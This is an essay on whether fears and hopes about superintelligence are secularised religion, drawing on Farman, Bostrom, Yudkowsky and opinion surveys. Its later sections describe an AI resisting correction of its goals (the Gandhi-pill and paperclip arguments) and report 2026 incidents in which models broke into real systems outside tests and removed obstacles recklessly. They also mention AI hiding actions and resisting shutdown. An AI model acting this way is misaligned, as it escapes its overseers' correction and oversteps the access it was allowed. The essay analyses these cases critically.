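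Van Geuns keeps the phrase "secular religion" but traces it to Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics, who wanted eugenics to become "an orthodox religious tenet of the future." Galton meant that science should replace religion as a guide for governments and private lives. For van Geuns, each such replacement requires a past that has become obsolete, so Galton needed religion to be a forerunner of science. Altman thanks our parents and grandparents for building the "scaffolding" of progress, and his company trains its models on what earlier generations wrote, then sells it back by subscription.

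Van Geuns therefore treats "secular religion" as "not a gotcha but a guidepost", and criticises Torres for trying to rescue dupes. This approach is close to *Mind out of Place*, and it draws attention to who owns the new intelligence, which Geraci's three features miss. It is less useful for testing what the manifestos predict. Historians also divide the past into agrarian and industrial ages, so doing this does not in itself make the manifestos prophecy, and whether an intelligence age follows depends on what the machines do.

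### Terminality

Farman calls secular thinking about the end "terminality". *human*, a set of numbered statements he wrote for The Immanent Frame in 2020, defines it as eschatology that "scientifically measures the increments of end-times", either for terminal patients or for a terminal humanity. Older visions of the end relied on judgements and returns, he writes, "But this one is science." For example, a doctor might tell a man with cancer that most people at his stage live less than a year. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* does something similar for the species with its Doomsday Clock, which in 2020 stood at 100 seconds to midnight.

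The patient is a better example than the clock because his doctor has records of thousands of earlier patients, whereas nobody has records of earlier humanities that died out. Experts set the clock's hands by judgement, and the seconds don't measure anything. So terminality covers both real measurements and judgements that only look like measurements, and forecasts of AI catastrophe include some of each. Farman sees that a sense of the end also plays a part. Without it, he says, climate science would feel very different even if all its facts stayed the same.

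Farman also thinks the dread and the hope have a common source. He says every leading threat to humanity's future, including global warming, nuclear war and AI, "has science and technology at its roots", and people also turn to science and technology for rescue. His example is General Electric, which makes both weapons and medical equipment, but this shows only that one company can sell both. The Singularity Institute is a better example because it plans to make superintelligence safe.

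Entropy is different because no one invented it. Farman argues in the 2017 essay that anyone who puts all meaning inside the universe must either find a way to beat entropy or accept a final collapse that makes the present absurd. He writes that "the great trick of information was to counter the anxiety of entropy." If intelligence keeps growing and spreading, the story need not end. Farman adds in passing that science has more or less dispelled heat death, the final running-down, for very large systems. This is too strong, since heat death is still a standard forecast for the universe and the fear therefore has a real basis.

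CASTAC's *Transhumanism, Tragic Humanism, and The View From Nowhere* helps explain why this fear can be so strong without religion. Secular humanists treated death as final and argued that it gives life its meaning, because people's choices matter when their time is limited. This can console someone who leaves children, books or a better town behind, but it doesn't help with extinction, after which nobody would be left for whom any of it could matter. The essay cites transhumanists' preoccupation with catastrophe, from the Lifeboat Foundation to Bostrom's lists of existential risks, as a sign that they are much less cheerful than their reputation suggests. On this account, a person could start from wholly secular premises and, out of fear of extinction, come to hope for an intelligence that never ends.

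Farman's use of "eschatology," however, makes his position harder to defend, because the word comes from theology and someone who objects to reading AI as Christian apocalypse might be expected to avoid it. The CASTAC essay does avoid such language, using "extinction scenarios" to escape the religiosity of "end-times." Farman can reply that he uses the word for any account of last things, religious or not, just as "cosmology" covers both Genesis and the Big Bang. That reply is consistent, but it obscures Moynihan's distinction between apocalypse, which completes the moral order of the universe, and extinction, which ends that order and leaves a physical world that was always indifferent to human values.

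Terminality, as Farman defines it, concerns endings of the second kind. Neither the death the doctor predicts nor nuclear war completes anything. Kurzweil's last epoch is much closer to the first kind, because the universe fulfils its purpose in that epoch. So Farman makes a stronger case that the movement's fears are secular than that its hopes are.

### Inherited belief or a similar answer

The dispute over AI repeats an older one about progress, which Moynihan retells. In 1949 the German philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the modern idea of progress is Christian eschatology in secular form, and therefore illegitimate. Hans Blumenberg answered in 1964 that the apocalypse had not come, and that during the long wait for it people began to see history as their own work. He argued that the idea of progress then took over a position that Christianity had created and left empty. Farman's view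 is close to Blumenberg's, in which people gave new answers to the questions they had inherited.

Sherbert (2024), in the dissertation *Transhumanism: A Religion without Religion*, sides with Löwith and calls transhumanism a "survival" of Christian ideology without its explicitly religious character. A list of resemblances is not enough to decide between the two views. A teacher who asks for the capital of France suspects copying when two students misspell "Paris" in the same odd way, not when both simply get the answer right. A wish to escape death is like the correct answer, because anyone who is going to die might come up with it. Useful evidence of inheritance would be a feature that Christianity gives us reason to expect but biology and computing do not.

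Moynihan suggests two candidates. One is the belief that history will reach a single best and final state, which a well-behaved superintelligence would find for us. The other is the belief that a universe full of minds is better than an emptier one. Theists used to assume that God had already filled the universe with minds, and some people in AI now treat filling it as a task. Neither belief follows from faster computers, nor does the purpose Kurzweil gives the universe. These are better evidence for the Christian reading than anything in Geraci's list, although a person could also reach the second belief simply by thinking that minds are good and more would be better.

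Records of how the ideas spread would help too. Bainbridge and Prisco borrowed from religion openly. Torres left an evangelical upbringing for transhumanism, which filled "a religion-shaped hole." This is direct evidence that the movement can replace a lost faith for one person, but it is weaker evidence about the people who devised the ideas. The surveys Farman cited don't settle the matter, because they recorded what members believed at the time and not how they were raised. It would be more informative to survey transhumanists raised as Christians and those raised without religion, and compare whether they expect a final state or a cosmic purpose.

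The best test would be a society that Christianity never reached. Russia is a poor choice because the movement Anya Bernstein studied there has its own roots in pre-revolutionary mysticism as well as Soviet science. Japan, one of the sites in *Spiritual Cyborg*, would be better, but Japanese enthusiasts can now read Kurzweil. The Polynesian cosmologies that Farman takes from Alfred Gell are more independent. They have no creator outside the universe, yet people feared that the cosmos could dissolve.

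This comparison matters because Moynihan thinks even the fear of entropy may be inherited from religion. Bertrand Russell, a firm atheist, was distressed that heat death would cancel all human achievement. Moynihan thinks people feel robbed of eternity only if some part of them still believes they were promised it. The Polynesian case is evidence that the fear of a cosmic ending, at least, can arise without that promise. But the case doesn't include Russell's complaint that whatever perishes was worthless, and the Polynesians responded by helping the dead dissolve, not by filling the universe with intelligence. Gell was also interpreting other people's fieldwork. The case therefore supports Farman about the fear but doesn't show where the hope came from.

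Whichever side is right about the origin of the forecasts, that doesn't settle whether they are true. In Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse*, Ruby Thelot argues that the AI apocalypse is no different from earlier ones, and that its warnings therefore matter less for policy than as an "expression of repressed ancient anxieties." The conclusion doesn't follow, because a doctor's prognosis can be right even if it frightens a patient just as sermons about hell frightened his grandfather.

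## What the reading implies for AI existential risk

In his 2020 statements for The Immanent Frame, Farman counts AI among the leading candidates for causing "human futurelessness", and he treats climate change as a plain fact. His account of terminality might suggest that AI catastrophe is only the latest story secular people tell about the end, but he does not draw that conclusion. He objects to how people have described the danger and to what they plan to do about it.

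### Friendly AI and Gandhi's pill

Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's early name for a superintelligence designed to keep values that are good for humans. He feared that a superintelligence might destroy people by accident. Maisonneuve illustrates this with a superintelligence built to make paperclips, which rearranges the atoms of everything within its reach, including people, into paperclips.

This fear led Yudkowsky to quarrel with Kurzweil. On SL4, the email list from which the Singularity Institute grew, he complained that Kurzweil was selling the idea that progress would go on as it had for the past century. In Yudkowsky's view, this "pseudo-Singularity" led only to luxuries such as superintelligent servants, while the real one could end in bliss or disaster, so scientists and rationalists had to prepare for it. Farman thinks Yudkowsky also wanted attention, since he timed a paper on Friendly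 AI to coincide with the film *I, Robot*. After the two became allies, Kurzweil drew people to the movement, and its agenda came from Yudkowsky's concerns.

The quarrel is a problem for the view that AI risk is a by-product of informatic cosmology. If the universe develops towards greater intelligence, and that is good, then a machine cleverer than any human is progress even if it only makes paperclips. Yudkowsky's fear makes sense only if intelligence can grow while everything valuable disappears. He expected superintelligence, as Kurzweil did, but did not assume that more intelligence is better in itself.

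Farman reports that by 2010, Singularitarians agreed that the way to protect humanity was for programmers to give a superintelligence the right values at the start, so that it would not later want to do terrible things. Their example was Gandhi, who would never willingly take a pill that would turn him into a killer. Farman calls this "Artificial Gandhi Intelligence".

Farman had told Michael Vassar, then the institute's president, about destructive alliances that might form between people and machines. Vassar dismissed them as anthropomorphism, the mistake of expecting machines to behave like humans. Farman replies that it is hard to think of anything more anthropomorphic than giving a machine "our values". He adds that the example turns Gandhi into "DNA-driven pacifist source code" and leaves out the social process of his life and the million people killed at the birth of Indian independence.

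But the example is about whether an agent keeps its goals, and it does not require a human-like mind. Suppose a machine has the single goal of making paperclips and expects to make a million. An engineer offers to change its goal to staples. If it accepts, it will make staples and no paperclips. Since it still judges the offer by the number of paperclips, it refuses. More generally, an agent with goal U that considers switching to goal V compares two expected results, both measured by U:

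E[U | it goes on pursuing U] ≥ E[U | it switches to pursuing V]

The left side cannot be lower as long as the switch changes nothing else, such as the agent's abilities or how others treat it. Singularitarians chose Gandhi because everyone knows what he would refuse. A machine does not have to be human to hold the human values in the example, just as a thermostat can keep a room comfortable without feeling cold.

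But a machine with slightly wrong values would resist correction for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill. Getting the values right beforehand therefore matters a great deal, and the example doesn't show how to do it. Farman's complaint about source code looks stronger now. Gandhi became a pacifist through his upbringing, his reading and decades of politics. AI companies now shape their models' behaviour by training them on human writing and on feedback, and nobody can check the values by reading a line of code. Training also changes a model from outside, whereas the argument about the pill covers only changes that an agent can refuse.

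Farman's other complaint is that "it isn't Gandhi setting the initial conditions". In 2010 the people with influence over the institute included Kurzweil, who advised the military, and Thiel. The pill argument makes this worry more serious, because a machine would preserve its owners' values as firmly as it would Gandhi's. But people who study existential risk had already seen the problem. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) listed among those risks the possibility that a small group would control the first superintelligence, and warned that the future might then reflect "only the idiosyncratic values of the owners or designers". The worry also assumes that somebody can make a machine hold chosen values, since otherwise it wouldn't matter who chose them.

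### What Bostrom counted as a catastrophe

Farman criticises the same paper in his encyclopedia entry. He finds it paradoxical that Bostrom counts it as a risk to humanity if human life continues but humankind's potential "to develop into posthumanity is permanently thwarted". If the whole idea of existential risk depended on ranking posthuman life above human life, anyone working to reduce the risk would also be working for posthumanity, perhaps unknowingly.

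The quotation is accurate, but it defines only one of Bostrom's four classes of existential risk.

| Class | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly | Nuclear war, or a badly programmed superintelligence |
| Crunch | Humans live on but can never become posthuman | Civilisation collapses and has too few resources left to recover |
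| Shriek | A posthuman world arises but contains very little of what is desirable | A small group imposes its values through the first superintelligence |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things we value | A race to colonise space rewards those who do nothing else |

Bostrom illustrates a bang with a superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the whole solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. People can fear this without wanting a posthuman future. A farmer might hope that her grandchildren will work the same land and never upload themselves. She might not mind a crunch that left the farm alone, but a bang would kill her grandchildren. Bostrom thought a crunch much less likely than a bang, and advised readers not to let it dominate their thinking.

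Farman is still right about crunches, and the details of Bostrom's list support him. One possible cause is a world government run by a "fundamentalist religious or ecological movement" that permanently stops technological progress. Bostrom imagines it keeping power through surveillance or mind control, which most people would hate anyway, but he lists it because the posthuman future would be lost. Another possible cause is "dysgenic" pressure, in which less intelligent people have more children. Bostrom doubted this would matter, because IQ scores were rising and genetic evolution is slow, but its inclusion fits Farman's complaint about transhumanism's links to eugenics.

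The definition has another awkward feature, which Farman does not mention. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or drastically curtail its potential. Some people would say that a superintelligence built on Earth is also intelligent life from Earth. Read literally, then, the definition might not cover a future in which Goertzel's "amazing superbeing" killed everyone and then flourished. Bostrom cannot have meant this, since he counts a machine that annihilates humankind as a "bang", one of his types of existential risk. The ambiguity arises because his wording, unlike the word "humans", could include a successor.

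*Calamity Theory*, a critique of existential-risk research that draws on existentialist philosophy, goes further and portrays Bostrom as treating mortality itself as a problem to solve by becoming posthuman. The 2002 paper supports this only in part. Bostrom points out that many people alive now very much want not to die. If their wishes decide what is desirable, he writes, then even a smooth transition to a posthuman world eighty years from now would be a major existential risk, because almost all of them would already be dead. He calls that "if" loaded and leaves the question open.

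Immortalism comes closest to the theory of existential risk in this passage, which is an argument for building superintelligence sooner. Someone who wants above all to escape death has to weigh the danger of superintelligence against the near certainty of dying without it. If the wish for immortality were the main motive for worrying about AI, we would expect the people who worry most to be reluctant to delay its development.

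Farman's objection has more force against an argument that Bostrom published a year later. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, quotes Bostrom's estimate that colonising our region of the universe one second earlier would add more than 10²⁹ human lives. But Bostrom argued for safety over speed because, if the colonised future would last a billion years, reducing the chance of losing it by one percentage point would be worth ten million years of it, far more than anyone could gain by hurrying. He concluded that utilitarians should make reducing existential risk their first, second, third and fourth priority.

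Almost all the value in this calculation lies in space colonies that many people don't want to build. Anyone who agrees with Farman that transhumanist futures "cannot be valued universally" can reject the calculation. But even someone who gives those future lives no weight still has to consider the more than eight billion people alive today.

### Whose world is ending

In the 2020 statements Farman also writes that "there is no universal human world that is going to end". He argues that people who speak of saving humanity are mobilising to save particular worlds, which they often call civilisation. He contrasts what he calls the White Anxious Class of Europe and North America with typhoon survivors in the Philippines, hungry people in Niger and indigenous nations in the burning Amazon, who would give different accounts of what threatens them. He quotes the Martinican poet Aimé Césaire, who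 wrote that the only thing worth beginning was the end of the world. Farman takes that world to be the one colonialism had made.

Farman's point is persuasive for many disasters. If the electricity grid and the banks failed for good, life in New York would be unrecognisable, while a village that grows its own food might carry on much as before. But a machine that used up the planet's matter would destroy the village too. The point still matters for deciding what to do first, because a family without food this month has a more urgent problem than superintelligence.

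If AI risk is mainly a Western preoccupation, surveys should show more worry in the West, and to some extent they do. In Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were more likely to be excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America were more likely to be nervous. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five American surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. Roser also cites a September poll in which 73 per cent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

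Yet the pattern is not purely Western. In *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, Gault (2026) reports that negative feelings outweighed positive ones in only three of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed in 2026, the United States, Egypt and Palestine, although a Gallup scientist called worry about AI "a uniquely Western phenomenon". In *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, Lippert (2026) describes pessimism about jobs and economic inequality in another survey of 37 countries.

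Most of these questions are also about something other than extinction. Ipsos asked about products and services that use AI, and a person can be excited about a translation app while fearing superintelligence. The 73 per cent comes from a question that mentioned survival, but pollsters asked only Americans. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. To test Farman's claim properly, someone would have to ask people in Niger and the Philippines about human survival too.

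Better evidence comes from China. In November 2026 Qiushi, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published Qing Yuan's (青原) essay on global AI governance, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan also complains, as Farman could have, that a few rich countries hold 87 per cent of large models and 91 per cent of the industry's venture capital, and that certain countries impose a single standard of values while ignoring the demands of the global South.

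So a writer can reject Western control of AI and still think that AI might kill everyone. That seriously challenges the idea that the fear belongs to one civilisation, though Chinese writers may not have arrived at it independently. The term "intelligence explosion" comes from English-language writing about superintelligence, and a commentary on Qiushi's website that July, Zhong Yan's (钟言) *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), uses Bostrom's paperclip machine example. The warning is also politically convenient, because Zhong Yan blames American policy for paying too little attention to safety.

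### Where the fear came from and whether it is justified

Gleiberman goes further than Farman on the origins of concern about existential risk, calling effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with charitable money, "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". In 2002 James Hughes advised transhumanists that they would win more support by focusing on safety and fairness. Gleiberman argues that leading transhumanists then shifted their emphasis from the promise of new technologies to the risk of catastrophe, while still calling for the same technologies. Gleiberman calls this "inoculation", meaning that admitting a project's flaws early protects it from later attack.

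This may well explain how the subject gained money and respectability, but it doesn't show that the warnings are false, and neither would religious origins. The origin of a belief counts against it when people would have held the belief whatever the facts were. So it is important to look for evidence that could have turned out differently, and that someone can accept without believing anything about the destiny of the universe.

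Yudkowsky's later position is hard to fit into Gleiberman's account. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, who runs the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, want the world to stop developing superintelligence, which would be strange if they were secretly promoting it. They also go further than most Americans, who would rather slow AI development than stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

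The case for stopping rests on three claims about engineering. Companies may soon be able to build machines far more capable than people, they do not know how to give such machines the goals they intend, and a machine with other goals could kill people as a side effect of pursuing those goals. Any of these claims could be wrong, but none requires minds to be transferable or the universe to have a purpose, and people can partly test the claim about goals on existing systems.

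During security tests in 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real computer systems outside the tests. In a September assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic judged its models' behaviour misaligned, meaning that it departed from what the developers intended. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, although Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. If the models had stopped when they found evidence that a system was real, the tests would have counted against the claim that developers cannot reliably control what their systems pursue.

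Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. This resembles Vassar's rebuke to Farman. It is a fair criticism of stories in which a computer longs for power, but it applies less well to these incidents. Zhong Yan, who quotes LeCun, explains OpenAI's case without assuming malice or ambition. In this account, the system was finishing its task and removed whatever was in the way. Zhong Yan adds that even if everything an AI says is safe, hundreds or thousands of small operations can add up to a result its designers never imagined.

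The incidents changed some minds. A columnist in The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) had thought that writing about AI as an existential threat was premature at best and scaremongering at worst, but began to take Soares's argument more seriously. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". His advice would slow down his own company if the labs took it, which is a reason to doubt that it is inoculation, though Gleiberman could call it that too.

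An AI that can break into a computer is still far from being able to kill everyone. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do that, AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of doom at 10 to 20 per cent, but says that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Farman's idea of terminality fits these percentages well, but it does not fit the break-ins, which are events that investigators can reconstruct.

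To get from the break-ins to extinction, a forecaster has to assume that AI will keep improving, and could defend that assumption with something like Kurzweil's curve. But the forecast needs only a few more years of improvement, by companies that are spending heavily to achieve it and that governments could still stop. It relies on the cosmology only if the forecaster thinks progress must continue because the universe tends towards intelligence.
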